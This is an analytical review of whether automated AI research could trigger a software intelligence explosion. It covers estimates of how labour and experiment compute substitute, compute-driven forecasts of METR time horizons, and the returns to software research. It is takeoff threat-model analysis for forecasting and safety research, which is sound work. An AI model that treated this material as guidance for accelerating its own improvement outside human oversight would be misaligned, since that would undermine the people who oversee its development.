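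There is some direct evidence that scale matters. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, describes research on this question in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He explains that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the main stage of training, algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

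Small models may still reveal an improvement that helps at large scale. If its advantage grows steadily with model size, researchers can test it on several small models and extrapolate. This fails when a technique depends on an ability that small models lack. For example, a method for making a model check its own long chains of reasoning would show no benefit on a model too weak to reason, however many times a company ran the test. Near-frontier experiments are probably a tighter bottleneck for techniques like this than for improvements that can be tested on small models, but nobody has measured how much of AI progress comes from each kind.

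The dispute matters for takeoff. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor, which leaves the ratio E/T unchanged. A company could avoid the problem if it stopped scaling up its models and kept its test models at a fixed level of capability, since each gain in efficiency would then let it run more tests. But what it learned at that level might not apply to more capable models.

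### Evidence from what AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's cover the whole period, and give 27 observations of one company in one year. The method relies on the practical meaning of σ. If w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose its inputs so that

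ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. σ is high if companies responded by using much more compute per employee, and low if that ratio barely changed. Whitfill and Wu fit this equation with a separate constant for each company, so that lasting differences in productivity do not distort the result.

Their second specification uses near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The price of one of these experiments is p × T, which rises as frontier models grow. The equation gains an extra term:

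ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

The two specifications give very different answers. In the first, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the second, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. With equal weights, 50 times more labour would make progress about 19 times faster if σ is 2.58, but no faster if σ is zero.

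Both results come from the same change in spending. Over the period, the share going to wages fell and the share going to compute rose. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, and a company that spends a larger share on something as it gets cheaper must be using it to replace something else. But frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and a company spends a larger share on something as it gets more expensive when it can't manage without it. Which result is right therefore depends on which price the companies were responding to.

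Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways, including these:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

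They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, with substitutes in the first specification and complements in the second. The results for the first specification are less consistent than that. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ is 0.89, slightly below one, which makes the inputs weak complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above one, but its standard error is about 0.65, so it can't rule out complements. The results for the second specification are more consistent, although not very precise. If we allow for errors in the underlying data, the upper end of the main estimate's range is about 0.7, the same as the manufacturing figure.

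The biggest weakness is the measure of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year puts research spending at nine times training spending, perhaps because the two sources define training differently. The regression's constant would absorb a constant error, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates would be biased. This could ruin the second estimate, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

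The fixed ratio also ties experiment compute to training compute. Suppose that companies bought more chips only because larger models work better. Experiment compute per employee would also rise in these data. In the first specification, this would count as evidence that compute replaces researchers. In the second, training compute is both a control and part of the outcome, so the regression fits the data almost perfectly for reasons that have little to do with research, and the estimate of σ depends on whether the number of employees happened to move with prices.

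Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first specification were correct, adding training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate drastically. This is a reason to prefer the second specification, though not a strong one, because training compute is built into the outcome and could shift the estimate even if raw compute were the right input. In both specifications, the headcounts include product and operations staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and all researchers count as equally skilled. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

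The model behind the estimates is still useful, because it shows why σ = 1 is a natural dividing line. Let β again measure how quickly improvements get harder to find, and let λ be the exponent on total research effort, which is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. With full automation and fixed chips, a software intelligence explosion requires

- λ > β if σ is above one,
- (1 − α) × λ > β if σ equals one,
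- β < 0 if σ is below one.

In the last case research effort has an upper limit, so progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

These conditions describe the very long run, and they can make the dividing line at ρ = 0 seem more important than it is. At ρ = −0.01 with equal weights, the ceiling is 2^100 times today's speed, and other limits would stop progress long before that. The size of ρ matters much more than its sign for forecasting the first few years after automation.

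### Estimates from the rest of the economy

Without a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, some forecasters borrow one from another industry. Researchers at Epoch AI noted that a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval puts σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They argued that if labour and compute were equally strong complements in AI research, a software intelligence explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. In Davidson's reconstruction of the argument, the pace of progress would approach the ceiling implied by ρ = −0.4, then slow as improvements got harder to find.

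Davidson gives several reasons why the manufacturing figure is a weak guide. ρ is hard to estimate in any industry, and estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. A forecast of automated research has to extend the formula across several orders of magnitude. Extrapolating this far is a serious problem because the curves for different values of ρ are almost identical within the range that economists observe. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.38 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 at ρ = 0. At a thousand times today's labour, the factors are 4.9 and 32.

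The value of ρ also depends on the time scale. Most studies measure how output changes in the first year or so after an increase in labour, when a factory still has the same machines and methods. Longer-run estimates of ρ are higher, and a ρ of zero describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that, over time, people invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. If automated researchers think very fast, they might redesign the research process in days or weeks, and ρ would be close to zero in practice.

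This seems right for the parts of the redesign that require only thought. But researchers also have to test a new research method. To check whether a kind of experiment that uses less compute predicts the results of one that uses more, they have to run some of the compute-heavy experiments. The adjustment could therefore take longer than Davidson suggests, even with very fast researchers.

Davidson also argues that the ceilings on the speed-up are implausibly low. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could invent better algorithms, make every part of the software more efficient, run smaller experiments and stop the failing ones early. Many of these gains have no close equivalent in, say, a washing-machine factory. Davidson considers a maximum speed-up of less than 10-fold implausible and one of less than 30-fold somewhat implausible, which would exclude nearly all of the estimates from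 other industries. However, the two sides disagree about the maximum speed-up itself. Someone who believes that compute is a tight bottleneck can accept a low ceiling, and Davidson concedes that this is a reasonable position to explore.

There may be several routes to better AI, and a company needs only one that works. It could extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models so that they can use tools, or have models generate data for their successors. Under the CES formula with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits research progress. But if the routes are real alternatives, the overall bottleneck is closer to that of the route that needs the least compute. How much this helps depends on how much progress the low-compute routes allow, since a company that abandons the others also gives up any advances it could make only through them.

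Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference between these values matters little in the early stages, when labour is 10 to 1,000 times today's level. This is true near the bottom of that range, but at the top the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0. In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, meaning that within a year, and without new hardware, better software has the same effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute.

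### Learning more from each experiment

All these estimates describe the effect of adding more workers of the same kind. Automated researchers may also be better than a company's current ones, and a better researcher can get more out of the same chips. In the CES formula, this would raise the effective amount of compute as well as labour.

Better experiment design can make a very large difference. If ρ is −0.4 and a company gets 50 times more labour with the same compute, it speeds up 3.5 times. If its new researchers also design experiments so well that they learn ten times as much from each chip, the formula gives a speed-up of about 20, and the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 57. The same thing happens in the near-frontier version if better researchers raise x, the factor for extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed and note that its value does not affect their conclusions as long as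 AI systems extrapolate no better than humans, a condition that could easily fail.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of researchers matters a lot. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing estimate implies for unlimited labour. These are only eight guesses, but anyone who accepts them has to reject either that ceiling or the idea that better researchers only add labour.

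A newer study, *TasteVal* (2026), measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and expresses good judgement as a multiplier on compute. Across four settings, the multiplier for Anthropic's Opus 5.0 rose with the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) it generated while working as the researcher, which means it rose with more thinking. In one setting, the model had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. In those runs it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

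Stopping experiments early is one of the gains that Davidson expected from abundant labour. The result is good evidence that thinking can replace some experiments, which counts against a σ of zero, at least for work of the size that the study could test. It doesn't show how long the gains continue. With its extra thinking, the most thorough setting also cost 42 percent more in total than the Opus 5.5 model. A company with fixed compute would have to generate those extra tokens on the same chips that run its experiments.

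*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the other side of the trade-off by giving AI researchers better hardware. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on eight research topics, first with an older type of chip and then with eight H100s. The average review score of the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, so the faster chips brought no consistent improvement. The study concludes that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit, not compute.

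This does not show that compute will stay unimportant. If labour and compute are complements, extra chips should do little for a researcher who can't use them well, but become more valuable as the researcher improves. The scores also came from an automated reviewer, which the same study found to be too generous to papers written by AI. The result does show that the scarce input can differ between AI researchers. A weak one may waste most of its experiments, so early improvements in judgement could save a lot of compute, while later ones would save less because there is less waste left to remove.

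### Measuring the curve directly

Research published in 2026 has not produced a better estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute that runs automated researchers but not experiment compute, which it notes could be a strong complement to labour and could therefore limit progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* listed experiments among several possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

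Experiments inside AI companies would help more than further analysis of old spending data. Ho and Whitfill agree in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and consider the existing data and assumptions shakier than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

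The survey would be cheap, but it could not reveal much about ρ. A manager would have to distinguish a speed-up of 1.38 from one of 1.41, and no manager can judge research progress that precisely. Answers about doubling could still help estimate today's elasticity, which is uncertain enough to be worth asking about.

To learn how the elasticity changes, a company would need to vary labour much more, across at least three levels. It could give several teams the same compute, keep some at full size, and cut the labour of others tenfold or a hundredfold. If the elasticity is constant, each tenfold cut slows research by the same factor. If ρ is −0.4 and the full-sized teams start with an elasticity of one half, the first tenfold cut slows research by a factor of about 4, and the second by a further factor of about 6. With AI labour, the company could also give some teams ten or a hundred times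 as many agents as they normally use, to measure the part of the curve that forecasts of takeoff depend on.

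## Delays when compute grows more slowly

Compute for AI research has grown so fast that companies may soon struggle to pay to keep it growing at that rate. Forecasters usually express the effect of a slowdown as a delay to some milestone, such as the first model that can do a month of a programmer's work. The delay depends on how much progress slows and how far away the milestone is.

### What a time horizon measures

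The milestones in these forecasts are usually *time horizons*. METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks, times human experts on most of them, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. This is the time a human expert would need, and the agent is usually several times faster.

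The tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check. The human experts are new to each project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

### A forecast driven by compute

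*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* connects time horizons to compute in two steps. The time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A, so better algorithms have the same effect as a larger training run. The speed of software progress follows the formula for exhaustion given earlier, with research labour left out:

v = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

If experiment compute E grows at a steady rate g, the speed of software progress settles at (λ/β) × g, where the extra experiments just make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If training compute also grows at g, and H rises as a fixed power γ of A × C, then

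growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so ten times the compute would make the horizon nearly eight times as long.

The forecast depends on γ staying the same as models improve. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope fitted the data fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some flattening at the top. But they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

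The slope may not be the same everywhere. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons came from this easy range, so forecasters who extend the past trend are assuming that later increases will be no harder.

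To estimate OpenAI's compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker first worked out its research and development spending from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They then converted dollars into computing operations, which required some guesswork about chips and prices. For later years, they used press reports of OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030 and assumed that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

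With slower compute growth, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are generally larger for longer tasks and higher reliability.

### Why distant milestones slip further

A constant slowdown is enough to produce growing delays, so they don't by themselves show that the bottleneck tightens as AI becomes more capable. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months and a shortage of compute stretches this to 8, each further doubling adds 4 months to the delay. The table also includes a case in which the slowdown begins after 18 months, as a simple version of OpenAI's projected path.

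| Doublings needed | No slowdown | Half speed from the start | Half speed after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 48 months | 30 months |
| 12 | 48 months | 96 months | 78 months |

If progress runs at half speed from the start, the target three doublings away slips by 12 months and the one six doublings away by 24, though both take twice as long as they otherwise would. If the slowdown begins later, the ratio of delayed to original arrival time also grows with distance. The nearest target doesn't slip at all, the next takes 1.25 times as long, and the furthest takes about 1.6 times as long. The bottleneck has the same strength throughout, but more of the time needed to reach distant targets falls in the slow period.

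Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach any given task length. If it is a quarter as long, it needs two more doublings to reach each milestone.

The published forecast fits this pattern. In it, slower compute growth delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability by about two years, and one-month tasks by about four. A month is about two doublings longer than a week, so each doubling in the slow period takes roughly a year longer than before. If the old doubling time was seven months, the new one is about nineteen. Progress is then between two and three times slower at both milestones, and the later one is delayed more only because it is further away.

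Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tried a version in which γ falls as training compute increases. This lengthens the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven. Each increase in training compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, so the return to training compute does fall with scale in this version. The model leaves out research labour, so the longer delay does not come from a fall in its effect.

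### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The forecasting model treats a better algorithm as equally useful at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the usefulness of the largest gains in language models depended on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, had reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

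They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend is extended to the training compute of 2023, switching to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a better balance between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of a total efficiency gain of about 3,400 times. At the smallest scales, the total gain could be only about 20 times.

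This extrapolates very far from the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Small errors in the slope for LSTMs could change the result a lot. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The broad finding is still hard to dismiss, because the advantage was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

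Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may therefore come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that keeps using the same modern design and only enlarges its training runs. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, the apparent improvement would stop immediately, however many researchers the company had.

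A second reason for time horizons to follow compute is that some gains appear only in larger training runs. In the forecasting model, slower compute growth means fewer experiments, and better or more numerous researchers might make up for some of the lost experiments. They could not so easily make up for gains that require a larger run, and might not even discover them in small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. If a company stopped adding compute, its models would stop improving once A reached T, even if automated researchers kept producing better algorithms.

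They also suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have larger ones every year, which would be another explanation for the historical pattern. If compute stayed scarce, human or AI researchers would look for methods that get more from runs of a fixed size. This is plausible, and academic laboratories already do it to some extent. But those laboratories have had a strong reason to look for small-scale gains for years, and the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale are modest. A frontier company with fixed compute would be better placed than a university, because it could still test ideas at today's largest scale.

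### What happened in 2026

The slowdown in the forecast begins around 2028, so evidence from 2026 cannot confirm or refute the predicted delay, but it does test the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute.

Time horizons grew much faster than the old trend. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already considered the prediction much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

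*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If it had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, after 29 months, but it got there in about 15 months.

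Errors in the human task times probably do not explain the faster growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the old pace of growth, an error of that size would shift every forecast date by about eight months.

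Compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that were still true, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would require compute to grow about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year. A single company can grow faster than the world for a while, but the gap is large. Local opposition has also begun to affect supply, and they cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

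The simple form of the model therefore predicted too little progress in 2026. Help from AI may be one reason, but it can't fully explain the error, because the faster trend seems to go back to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero. Reinforcement learning probably contributed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and most of METR's original tasks are of this kind.

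Progress on less tidy work may be much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of about 27 hours, while the companies' figures for their own research work give about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, and some may be impossible for anyone, so part of the gap may not reflect ability. But the gap for OpenAI is a factor of 133, or about seven doublings. If a compute shortage stretched the doubling time from 4 months to 8, each of those doublings would take 4 months longer, so a milestone in real research would slip by 28 months more than the same milestone on METR's tasks.

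### Whether AI's help can offset slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker briefly consider a model that includes research labour. They give labour about two thirds of the weight in research effort and assume staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. The difference is small because larger training runs provide roughly two thirds of that growth, and labour doesn't replace them.

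We can use the same formula to calculate how much AI help would cancel the slowdown. If compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth rate halves, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. It would have to keep growing at that rate, because improvements get steadily harder to find.

Recent growth in AI's help may not be far below this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes the company's progress about 1.7 times faster. Cotra calculated from the same assessment that doubling the speed of progress would take a four-fold to nine-fold labour uplift. If uplift rose from nothing to that level between February 2025 and November 2026, and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, total research labour grew between 3.5-fold and 5.6-fold a year. Only the top of this range would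 cancel a halving of compute growth. The calculation also assumes that labour can substitute for experiment compute with a constant elasticity and that new algorithms do not need larger training runs. If either assumption is wrong, AI would have to help more.

Whether AI research is automated before compute growth slows may matter more than these rates. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say their model stops applying once better software can sustain its own acceleration, so the 2033 date might never be tested. If research is automated only after 2028, slower compute growth would delay automation too, and the delay would be longer the more doublings remained.

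## Improvements that get harder to find

Even a laboratory with plenty of researchers and chips would slow down as the remaining improvements got harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI companies have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

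### The Jones equation

Economists usually model this with an equation that Chad Jones published in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A) × (dA/dt) = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI research means software efficiency. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. I is the amount of research input, and θ is a constant that sets the units. As before, λ is the exponent on research input, which is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed amount of research keeps A growing at the same rate, but if β is positive, growth slows unless research input keeps rising. The formula for software progress given earlier is the same equation with research input split into labour and experiment compute.

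The difficulty of finding improvements depends on how much researchers have already discovered, whereas a bottleneck depends on which input is scarce today. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. A laboratory that has made its software 100 times more efficient will then improve it at a tenth of the original rate with the same staff and chips. To regain its old pace, it needs ten times as much research input overall, whichever input is scarcest. A rival with the same resources but the older software would improve ten times as fast because it has more left to find.

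The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise their findings as showing that steady progress in these industries has required more and more research. The same appears to be true of the American economy as a whole. From 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15 percent a year, or nearly 30-fold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year, or about 2.5-fold.

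Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined these American figures in *Estimating Idea Production* and found them weaker than they look. Bloom and co-authors measured research input as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of college-educated men. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual statistical standard, that this measure has no effect on productivity. They also found that the two series rise together so closely that 67 years of data help tell λ and β apart only about as well as three independent observations would. Few people doubt that research raises productivity, so Bloom and co-authors' conclusion is still plausible, but it rests more on that prior belief than on the data.

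### The threshold of 1

The returns to software research, r, combine the two exponents:

r = λ/β

If λ is 1, the Jones equation implies that A^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that total doubles A^β, so efficiency, A, doubles 1/β times, and 1/β is r. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. For the American economy this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27.

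Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above one. Bloom and co-authors found that progress in semiconductors takes ever more research. Yet Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an estimate of r of about 7 for computer hardware, meaning the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it counts savings from manufacturing experience and larger factories as results of research. Still, the finding that progress takes ever more research does not alone show whether r is above or below one.

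The threshold of one matters once AI systems do all the research. Eth and Davidson explain it with a toy model in which a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one. The model then predicts infinite efficiency after eight months, which is impossible, so the returns must fall at some point.

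In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers share the work. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and at r = 0.8, each takes about 19 percent more. The table shows how these changes compound if the first doubling takes a month.

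| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 3 doublings (8-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 12 months | 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2 months | 2.5 months |

Near the threshold, r makes little difference to the first few doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, an eightfold improvement takes less than a month longer with an r of 0.8 than with an r of 1.2, but a thousandfold improvement takes about four times as long. Slowing progress can also be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7 and the same first doubling time, software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

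These figures apply only if a thousand researchers do a thousand times as much work as one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for duplicated work by multiplying the exponent by p, which makes the factor 2^(p × (1/r − 1)). If p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 6 percent less time at r = 1.2 and 9 percent more at r = 0.8. The threshold stays at r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually on either side of it.

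### Returns when only labour grows

If AI companies automate research while their compute stays fixed, only labour grows, and the returns are lower than in the past, when compute grew too. In the earlier formula, v = k × L^a × E^b × A^(−β), the returns, r, are (a + b)/β when labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate, and a/β when only labour grows. If a is a third of a + b, r falls to a third of its historical value.

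So the r that decides whether progress accelerates depends on both the bottleneck and how hard improvements are to find. It falls if β rises or if a, the elasticity of progress to labour, declines as labour becomes abundant. A forecaster who holds this r constant throughout a takeoff therefore also assumes that the bottleneck stays constant, unless changes in a and β happen to cancel.

### Published estimates of r

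Erdil and colleagues had their best data for computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024 and measured how each version's playing strength compared with the last. They also measured how much stronger the program becomes on faster hardware, so Erdil and colleagues could convert gains in strength into gains in efficiency. A rise of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. The researchers estimate r at about 0.83, which would mean that progress slows.

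For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues' median estimate of r is higher, at 1.4. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and they approximated research input by the number of people publishing on both computer vision and deep learning. Their central estimates for other areas were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

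Eth and Davidson start from these results and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of 4. They argue that r for AI is higher than efficiency data suggest, because companies also find better ways to use finished models and give models new abilities. Each of these might double r, and applying both in full would raise the 1.4 for image recognition to 5.6. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, but the adjustments are large compared with the evidence behind them.

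Ho and Whitfill's estimate is the most relevant because it concerns language models. They used published papers on natural language processing and deep learning to measure research input, and their central estimate is 1.89. The same method gives 1.26 for computer vision.

They also tried a second measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96. For language models, this estimate differs by a factor of two from the one based on counting papers, and the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation and got about 1.

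*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures a different quantity, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability. This determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips, and in the paper's model it must fall as one of two conditions for an explosion. The paper's estimate of r is 1.07, an average of four sources that disagree widely. Dividing each source's rate of progress by the same growth in research staff gives values from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest value counts only the gains that are equally large at every scale of training.

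| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
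| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall, by judgement | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software with fixed compute, by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on Epoch AI's work on image recognition and other software. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, also takes its default of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. If the number of published papers is a poor measure of research effort, most of these figures are wrong in the same direction.

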